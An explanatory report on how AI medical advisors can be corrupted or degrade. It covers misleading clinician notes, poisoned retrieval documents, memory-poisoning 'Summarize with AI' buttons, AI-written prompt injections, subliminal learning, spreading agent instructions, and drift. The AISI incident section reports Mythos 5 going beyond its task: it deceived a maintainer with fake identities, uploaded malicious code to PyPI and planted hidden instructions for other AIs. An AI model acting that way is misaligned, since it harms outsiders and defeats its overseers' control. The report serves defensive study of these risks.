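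Rewording the same claim is a better test, and it shows that wording does matter. The models accepted false claims more often when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed them, and also when it warned of serious consequences from ignoring them. But acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt said that many people supported a claim, so an appeal to popularity works against an attacker.

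These models were asked to judge whether the medical information was correct. A model that accepts a false recommendation even then will probably also repeat it when a doctor asks only for a summary of the note. One planted sentence could affect a patient's treatment this way.

Misleading clinical text can also sway newer models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash misleading notes from a supposed clinician on 61 cases, each run 20 times. The models repeated fewer of the harmful suggestions when the prompt described the clinician as inexperienced or uncertain. An attacker who forges a confident note from a consultant would therefore be more likely to succeed than one who forges a hesitant note from a trainee.

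False content can get past protections against hidden instructions. A filter that looks for commands won't flag a false sentence about cold milk, and a model that resists every hidden instruction may still rely on that sentence. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the advice by deleting true information. If someone removes warfarin from the mother's record, the pharmacy chatbot can reason correctly from what it reads and still wrongly tell her daughter that ibuprofen is fine.

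### Poisoning the document library

Many advisors use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a library for passages relevant to the question and gives the model both the question and the passages. A hospital might use this to keep answers in line with its own guidelines. An attacker who can add or alter a document in the library can affect the advice without knowing who will ask.

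The attack has to succeed twice, since the search must pick the poisoned document and the model must then follow it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) measured the second probability for medical advice. They tested 13 open models on questions accompanied by at least one poisoned document, such as a fake guideline update containing harmful instructions. For comparison, they put harmful instructions directly into users' questions. Another language model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, where 3 or more counted as severe. The table gives the range across the 13 models without added defences.

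| Where the attacker's text was | Severe harm | Moderate or severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's question | 64.2% to 98.5% | 74.6% to 100% |
| In a retrieved document | 1.6% to 64.1% | 53.1% to 92.2% |

Poisoned documents caused less severe harm than poisoned questions in every model. The answers often misrepresented or misframed the evidence without giving a dangerous dose or treatment. This fits the idea that models follow their users more readily than the documents they read. But the attacks on questions used medical exam problems, while the attacks through documents used questions about research findings, so the type of question may explain some of the difference.

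Specialised medical models did worse than general ones. When given a poisoned document, the six medical models gave severely harmful advice in 43% of cases on average, compared with 15% for the seven general models. The best model, a general one from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion weights, did so in only 1.6% of cases, apparently one out of 64. The *Lancet Digital Health* study also found that some medically trained models did considerably worse than GPT-4o. A hospital that chooses a model because it is labelled as medical may be making its advisor easier to corrupt.

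The exact rates deserve some scepticism. The grading model produced unreadable output for about 27% of the attacked answers across all the set-ups tested, and the researchers counted each of these as unsafe. Two other language models agreed with the main grader on whether a document attack caused severe harm only 75% to 78.5% of the time. The ranking of severe harm for these attacks held up well with one of the two and poorly with the other. All 13 models tested are also well behind the current leading models.

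These rates also don't give the overall risk to a patient, because every test case already included a poisoned document. If, to use invented numbers, the search picked the poisoned document for 5% of relevant questions and the model then gave severely harmful advice in 20% of those cases, the overall rate would be 1%. An attacker could raise it by writing a document that closely matches a common question, such as one about warfarin and painkillers. The attacker would still have to get the document into the library, which is easy if the advisor searches the open web and much harder if a hospital's pharmacists approve every page.

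### From a click to a biased recommendation

Injected text normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, unless the assistant stores it as a memory. The clearest evidence that people are attempting this kind of memory poisoning outside the laboratory comes from the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft described. Its security researchers found about 50 prompts hidden in them by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. The companies responsible were in fields including health, finance and legal services.

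A company puts an ordinary-looking button on its web page that links to a popular AI assistant. The link's address contains a prompt the company wrote. When a visitor clicks the button, the assistant opens with the prompt already in the input box and may run it immediately. In the prompt, the company asks the assistant to summarize the page, as the visitor expected, and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

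If the assistant complies, it saves a note alongside facts about the visitor, such as her preferred writing style. Weeks later, when she may have forgotten the button, she asks the assistant to recommend a product. The software gives the model her question and the note. The model treats the note as her own preference and recommends the company more favourably than it otherwise would.

The visitor clicked, but she asked only for a summary. The company had no authority to change what her assistant remembers, so this is an attack even if the company considers it marketing. Every case Microsoft found came from a real business, including one that sold security products, rather than from hackers or scammers.

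Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its promoters advertise it as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers. Some companies didn't just ask for trust but also tried to store whole passages of advertising copy. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's.

The same technique could help an attacker with no connection to the company. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant with a note to trust such a site may also give more weight to what strangers post there. A stranger's false claim about a drug could then benefit from the site's undeserved reputation.

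How often the buttons work is much less certain. The researchers demonstrated the steps with an invented website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved memories. They do not report how many people clicked a real button, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed as a result. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The count of prompts may also be too low, since it covers only links found in email.

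The worst outcomes in Microsoft's account are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted memory. In another, a small business puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice and fails when the market crashes. Both outcomes also depend on the person acting on a single recommendation without checking it. Microsoft sells tools that search for these links, so it has some interest in making the threat vivid, but the prompts are real and many are visible in the links.

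Even a well-trained model could find a planted memory hard to reject, because the prompt arrives as if the user had typed it and asking an assistant to remember a favourite source is a normal request. Training against hidden instructions in documents would help more with another method Microsoft describes, in which an attacker puts instructions to store a memory in a web page, email or file that the assistant reads. An attacker can also persuade people to paste in a prompt that changes the memory.

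Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories. A strange entry would stand out in that list, but a note that a real health website is a good source looks like something the user might have asked the assistant to save.

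## Can another AI system do the corrupting?

People planned and carried out the attacks on training data, prompts and memories, but AI systems can now do much of that work. A person could use an AI system as a tool to help corrupt an advisor. An AI system could also exceed its instructions and damage something the advisor depends on, or pass a flaw to another model without anyone intending harm.

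### Breaking into a network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

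AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. In a well-run company, somebody might notice an intruder during those 15 hours. Real systems also vary. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

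Safeguards make it much harder to use a public AI product for hacking. OpenAI reports that, in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can run an open model on his own computer, where no company can monitor him or close his account. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also warned that open models might not match closed models' more recent jumps in ability within the same time.

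An AI advisor's weights, system prompt and document library are files on servers, so an intruder who can edit them doesn't need an accomplice inside the company. When Yang and colleagues added one line, GPT-4 recommended ibuprofen with warfarin to most patients.

Cheaper break-ins also make more advisors worth attacking. If an attempt costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$ and brings in $V$ when it succeeds, it pays when

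$$pV > C.$$

A small pharmacy can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack. Suppose a dishonest seller of painkillers could earn $2,000 by biasing the pharmacy's chatbot, and one attempt in five works. The expected return of $400 would not cover a skilled hacker's wages, but it would cover $168 of computing. The real cost would be higher, because the attacker would still have to find the right file and change it without anyone noticing, and AISI did not test either step on an advisor.

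An attacker can also have an AI system write prompt injections, which don't require a break-in. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's programming agent improve existing attack methods. The new attacks succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter open model that Meta had trained to resist injection, compared with 56% for the best earlier method. This suggests that a defence can do well against known attacks and soon afterwards fail against new ones that no human devised, though the target was not one of the leading commercial models and the study was not about medical advice.

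### An AI system that went beyond its task

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the challenge. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. No AI advisor was corrupted, and AISI's *Incident Report* says that its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

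The incident matters for AI advisors because they depend on shared software. The program that runs a medical chatbot contains many open-source components that its operator did not write and may update automatically. Malicious code in one of them could run on the chatbot's server with the same permissions as the rest of the program. It could change the system prompt, or change the answer after the model had written it, and tests of the model alone would not detect either change.

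In a separate incident, such code did reach other people's computers. A testing partner had mistakenly left Mythos 5 connected to the internet during another exercise, and the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which, according to Anthropic, most Python software is installed. Within about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. Neither Anthropic nor Security Affairs mentions an AI advisor among those systems.

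AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking, both common in such tests, and did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. However, Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when it had everything it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35.

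In October, AISI (2026) published an account of why this happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), the technical report behind it, describes what happened when researchers replayed the situation. Asked directly, Mythos 5 often said that the attack would harm a real person, yet it often attacked in the same situation. It also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and these always favoured carrying on. Asking a model about its intentions is therefore a poor way to find out what it will do.

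The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver the code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
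| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain. In 89% of its runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when that model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

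Whether such an event counts as an attack or a malfunction depends on whose system we are discussing. From Anthropic's perspective, Mythos 5 malfunctioned, since nobody told it to deceive a maintainer. If a chatbot installed the code, its operator would have to make the same repairs as after a human attack.

### Traits that pass through neutral text

A flaw can also pass from one model to another without an attack or any model breaking a rule. Developers often train one model, the *student*, on text written by another, the *teacher*, because this costs less than paying people to write examples. OpenAI's models passed on a habit of mentioning goblins this way, but anyone could have found it by searching the training text.

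In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

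Harmful traits passed to the student in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect generally required the teacher and student to have the same starting model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let both start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training shift its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. When the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by about

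$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta.$$

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, we multiply the two movements together:

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the text is about. Copying the teacher's numbers pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, and the love of owls is stored in those weights too. If the two models start from different weights, the student's $J$ no longer matches the teacher's shift and the argument fails. (It covers only one small step, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect survives ordinary training.)

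Suppose a pharmacy chain trains its chatbot on answers from a larger model that has a hidden preference for one brand of painkiller. Deleting every answer that names the brand might not remove the preference if both models started from the same weights. Using a larger model from a different family should make this much less likely. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, also found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, were usually enough to suppress the effect. All of this evidence comes from laboratory work, and a love of owls, one of the traits tested, is much simpler than a habit of giving bad advice about one drug.

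### Instructions that spread between agents

Agents that read one another's output can spread corruption without any further training. A hospital might have one agent summarise incoming letters, another update the patient's record and a third advise the doctor. If a letter contains a hidden instruction or a false claim, the first agent may copy it into the summary, and the second may copy it into the record. The advisor then reads it there, with nothing to show that it came from outside the hospital.

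An instruction can spread further if it also makes each agent repeat it. If an agent's output reaches $k$ others and each obeys and repeats the instruction with probability $q$, one affected agent produces on average

$$R = kq$$

more. Above 1, the instruction tends to spread, and below 1 it dies out. GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.21% of indirect injections in OpenAI's test. If its chance of repeating an instruction were the same, each message would have to reach about 480 agents for $R$ to pass 1. Few chains of agents are that large, but a shared document library could be.

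Older models were far more vulnerable. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a million agents that talked in pairs and could exchange pictures. They gave one agent a malicious picture, and after about 30 rounds of conversation it had affected nearly all of them.

AISI's July incident provides some evidence from outside a simulation. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. They had the same task and the material helped them with it, so this was not quite an infection. The agent also planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might obey them, but AISI's public summary does not describe any system doing so.

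### Do defenders gain as much?

Network owners can also use models that find ways into a network, so that they can close them. AISI has used advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand security flaws in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws.

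Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of them relied on a new kind of weakness. The attackers used freely available tools with cheap models to exploit organisations that had neglected basic precautions. In its statement, the agency did not say how many of the attacks succeeded or whether the same attackers would have struck without AI.

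The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacking program gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such clear signal, and a mistaken repair can take down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

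This argument is stronger for AI advisors, because a repair can also change the advice without taking the system down. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC wants organisations to install security fixes within hours, which leaves little time to check for side effects. Anthropic's engineers exposed the dropped-token bug with an ordinary change, made under no pressure from an attack. Delay is risky too, since a published fix can show attackers what to look for on servers that don't yet have it. Large AI companies have staff to test and install fixes quickly, but a clinic that set up its chatbot once and left it alone still has flaws that others have fixed.

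## Does an AI advisor get worse with time?

A model's weights are numbers in a file and do not wear out. The circuits that hold them can age and make errors, but an intact copy of a model from 2020 would still compute the same probabilities for the same question. Its advice may nevertheless get worse as patients change, laboratories buy new equipment, and doctors revise their guidelines. The company that runs the model may also alter the software or replace the model.

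### Kinds of drift

*Input drift* is a change in what the advisor reads. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a rise in the average age of a hospital's patients. A new scanner could also cause input drift. *Concept drift* is a change in the right answer to a given input, as when radiologists revise their view of which marks on a scan are signs of disease.

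In *behavioural drift*, the system itself changes. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a language model's supplier can change how a medical product behaves by releasing a new version of the model, even if the product's makers have not touched their own code. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes such a change as silent to the product's makers.

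One formula covers all of this. Let $x$ be what the advisor reads, $f(x)$ its advice, $y$ the right answer, and $L$ the harm the advice does when the right answer is $y$. The average harm is

$$\sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, L(f(x), y).$$

Input drift changes $P(x)$, or how common each input is. Concept drift changes $P(y \mid x)$, the relationship between inputs and correct answers, and behavioural drift changes $f$, the advisor's mapping from inputs to advice. If the weights and software stay fixed, so does $f$, but the average harm can still rise if the advisor meets more of the cases it handles badly or if its old answers have become wrong.

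### A new blood test at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. According to *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025), the model estimates each patient's one-year risk of hospital admission from 48 pieces of information. One is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood.

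In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit, and the results began to shift. The model's training data came from 2018, when the laboratories used the old kit. The model consists of decision trees, which sort patients by whether a value is above or below a threshold. As an invented example, suppose one tree treats an LDH above 250 as a sign of higher risk, and the new kit reads 20 units lower. A patient whose blood would have given 260 on the old kit now gets 240, and the tree puts her in the lower-risk group even though neither her health nor the model has changed.

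The shift was gradual, presumably because each patient's number changed only when she next had the test. Clalit's monitoring software flagged it in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit. Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new values. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have moved the risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

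These effects are small, and Noori and colleagues do not report that any patient's care suffered. They warn that the same shift in a more influential input could have had a larger effect. Strictly speaking, Clalit also had some concept drift, because an LDH of 240 no longer meant what it used to.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a medical-records company, to warn staff that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses were getting too many.

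Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. (One of them chaired the committee that turned the model off.) Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with a fever had bacterial sepsis before the pandemic. If another 100 patients then arrive with a fever from Covid-19, only 30 in 200 have bacterial sepsis, so the probability falls from 30% to 15%. A model that learned the old figure still raises the alarm for all 200.

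Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found the same thing happening elsewhere. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first Covid-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients, but this explains only part of the rise. The number of patients fell by 35%, which would have raised the share flagged to only about 14% even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert. The number of alerts per day also rose, by 43%.

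Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. They note that even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

Michigan's nurses noticed the drift because the alarm kept going off, but a nurse at Clalit would be unlikely to notice that a risk score was one point too low.

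Some drift reverses by itself. A model at Mount Sinai in New York predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who attended, on ordinary days it correctly ranked the first as the higher risk 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noori and colleagues report that this fell by up to 8.4 percentage points during severe weather.

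### Do 90% of models get worse?

Papers on monitoring sometimes state that nearly all AI models get worse with time. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which studied a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, states that "over 90% of AI models can experience temporal performance degradation". That figure comes from tests much narrower than the claim, reported in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022).

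They took four standard methods for predicting a number: a form of linear regression, two methods based on decision trees, and a simple neural network. They applied each to 32 sets of records. These covered the next day's weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 shares. Each model learned from one year of data, and the researchers then measured its error on data from a later date. If $\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)$ is the average squared error when the model was new, the relative error after a time $\Delta t$ is

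$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0 + \Delta t)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Degradation occurred in 91% of the 128 combinations of method and data.

That percentage includes slow, mild decline as well as sudden failure, and the paper gives no minimum decline for a model to be counted. The 128 results are also far from independent, since 26 of the 32 sets of records concern flights or shares. Some models stayed accurate for years.

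The study's more useful finding is that a model can fail without any obvious change in its data. Vela and colleagues avoided records with abrupt changes like the one in Michigan. On one dataset, the neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear model stayed accurate. This is a good reason to keep checking a risk model such as Clalit's, which uses one of the four methods the study tested. The results can't be used to estimate what share of today's chatbots get worse, because the study included no language models and no medical advice.

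### Does drift affect general-purpose models?

A sepsis model is trained for one task on one group of patients, so almost any later change takes it further from its training conditions. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this reasoning does not simply carry over to language models. Nobody trained these models for a particular clinical task or population, and most clinical work was unlike their training data from the start. A hospital therefore can't assume that a language model will get worse because its patients have changed.

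This argument is fairly persuasive about input drift. If a laboratory report prints the normal range beside the LDH result, a chatbot can take the range into account, though it might ignore it, whereas Clalit's model received only the number. But Kellogg and colleagues themselves expect a language model to behave differently from one population to another in ways that are hard to predict, and their paper includes no experiment to test their argument. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records also trains it on a particular population, which brings back some of the old problem.

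The argument does not rule out concept drift, and Kellogg and colleagues themselves include out-of-date knowledge among the things that can make a language model perform badly.

### Outdated medical knowledge

If a regulator withdraws a painkiller in March, a chatbot whose training text ends in January may keep recommending it until its maker trains a new model or the software tells it about the withdrawal.

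*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 medical questions whose answers changed when researchers updated a review of the evidence. One was whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review found too little evidence to say, and the 2019 review found they may help a little. Eight language models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time.

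The models could only answer yes, no or not enough evidence, so random guessing would have produced the outdated answer a third of the time. Many of these mistakes may therefore have been due to ignorance. The paper's larger set of 16,501 questions provides better evidence of a bias towards the past. On those questions, the models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The researchers also searched one model's training data and found that older reviews came up more often, since people had had longer to cite them.

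Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, ran a test that distinguishes outdated knowledge from ignorance. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that a medical organisation had revised. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible but invented ones, and "I don't know". GPT-5, a model from 2025, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the old one 15.1%, and an invented one 2.9%. If it had been guessing among the three incorrect recommendations, it would have chosen an invented one twice as often as the old one, but it did so only about a fifth as often, which suggests that it had learned the old guidance.

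Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cut-off date, when a model's training text ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in that text. A chatbot may therefore not follow a guideline even if it came out before the chatbot's cut-off date.

Letting the model look things up, the obvious remedy, had mixed results. In a separate comparison, one search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the software found the right guideline along with other documents, and Guan and colleagues blame the conflict between them.

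A model may not fully apply a new guideline even when given its text. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and text from the revised guideline each time. Another language model graded the answers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. An answer could fall short by leaving out which patients the new advice applied to, or by making a weak recommendation sound strong.

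Many of these omissions were minor, since 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were still clinically correct. But about one answer in 12 was wrong, even though the model had been given the right guideline. Withdrawn recommendations may be among the easier changes for a model to incorporate. A small open model fully incorporated 72.0% of revisions that removed a recommendation, compared with 41.1% of those that replaced one with another.

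### Long conversations

Advice can also get worse within a single conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and their follow-up questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and lost 25 points. Every model's score fell, but this doesn't prove that the length of the conversation caused the decline, because follow-up questions may be harder.

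*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models the same task either all at once or in pieces over several turns. All five models did worse when the task came in pieces. The drop varied by model and task, and was smallest for summarising.

One cause seems to be that models rely too heavily on their own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models can do worse on mathematics problems when those replies stay in the conversation. If the pharmacy chatbot assumes early on that the woman's mother takes no other medicines, it may keep relying on that assumption after she mentions the warfarin.

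Looking up documents does not remove the decline, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026). Some systems lost accuracy as soon as the question came as a series of conversational clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it in later turns. The decline is not inevitable, though, since at least one model kept nearly all its accuracy.

Some models improve early in a conversation. *PASK* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help before the user asks for it, followed conversations of up to 60 turns, or about half an hour. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 by turns 9 to 12, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini's fell from 86.7 to 70.3 over the conversation.

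This kind of wear is easy to undo, because a new conversation starts without the old replies. But the woman would have to list her mother's medicines again, and might forget one.

### Stale memories

An assistant's saved notes carry over into new conversations. An attacker can plant a false note, but a true note can also become false when circumstances change. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot noted in January that the mother took no regular medicines, and her doctor put her on warfarin in February. In June, the chatbot could rely on the January note and tell her daughter that ibuprofen is fine, even though taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

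Such notes build up if nobody deletes them. If an assistant holds 40 notes and each has a 2% chance of going out of date in any month, the expected number of stale notes after a year is

$$40 \times (1 - 0.98^{12}) \approx 8.6.$$

The 2% is invented, and the true rate depends on the subject. Although a date of birth never changes, a blood-pressure reading may be outdated within hours.

Noori and colleagues measured how stale information can affect an advisor, though the advisor was a risk model and not a chatbot. The intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern uses the model, called BEACON, to warn of failing circulation, partly based on a blood test for lactate. For patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON put the risk at 0.18 on average when the latest laboratory result was less than two hours old, and at 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

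The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so it treated the lack of a recent test as a good sign. A doctor who saw the score falling might think the patient was recovering when nobody had taken blood. The developers had looked for this effect before BEACON went into use and found only a small one, because their test left out the times when measurements were missing.

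BEACON may also be changing the data it depends on. Doctors ordered a lactate test in the four hours after an alarm 74% of the time, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctors may have already seen that the patient was getting worse. If alarms prompt tests, a recent test gives the model less evidence of what a doctor thinks.

### Training on model-written text

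Developers replace old models with new ones, which should fix outdated knowledge. But earlier models wrote some of the text that new models learn from. This can lead to *model collapse*, a loss of variety and accuracy as each generation learns from the one before.

Rare information is the most at risk. Suppose that one page in 1,000 mentions an unusual drug interaction, and that a model which has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 pages to train its successor. The chance that none of the pages mentions the interaction is

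$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If that happens, the successor never learns about the interaction, and neither does any model that learns only from the successor.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse with a small language model in *Nature* in 2024. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that such experiments discard most of the original data at each step. When they kept the human-written text and added the models' text to it, the models did not collapse.

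Real developers can keep their old text too, and commercial models have continued to improve as AI-written text has spread across the web. Model collapse therefore remains a laboratory result. Narrower flaws can still pass from one generation of models to the next, as the habit of mentioning goblins did in OpenAI's models.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

People suspected companies of quietly making their models worse even before the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at judging whether a number was prime had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

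Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from usually saying yes to usually saying no would show the same fall without having lost any skill. They made a similar point about a programming test, which counted the June version's code as a failure because the model had put formatting marks around it that stopped it from running. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that this did not show it had lost an ability.

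Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with a mixture of prime and other numbers. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. They attributed the drop partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. That fits the critics' distinction, since the model might still have been able to do the reasoning but stopped doing it when asked in the old way.

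The distinction matters much more to a developer, who may be able to restore the old performance by rewording the prompt, than to the woman at the pharmacy. If the chatbot's instructions suited the March version and the supplier replaced that version in June, she gets a worse answer even though the new model could have given her a better one with different instructions.

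## What harmful recommendations result, and do people act on them?

A fault in the pharmacy chatbot can hurt the woman's mother only if it changes the advice and the woman then follows it. People follow some kinds of bad advice much more readily than others.

### Forms of harmful advice

The most obvious kind of harmful recommendation is advice to do something dangerous, such as taking ibuprofen with warfarin. A random fault rarely produces the same dangerous advice repeatedly, so repetition suggests an attack or training on bad examples.

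An advisor can also leave out a warning, and the woman would notice only if she already knew about the bleeding risk.

False reassurance harms people by making them wait to get help. If a chatbot attributes chest pain to indigestion, the patient may lose the hours in which a hospital could have treated a heart attack, even though the chatbot recommended nothing dangerous. A model that agrees too readily with its users is prone to giving false reassurance, as ChatGPT was after the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

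Advice that favours somebody's profits may do each customer very little harm. For example, a customer might pay more for a painkiller that works, have nothing to complain about, and buy it again.

Needless alarm sends healthy people for scans and makes staff more likely to ignore the next warning. Visible nonsense mostly wastes time.

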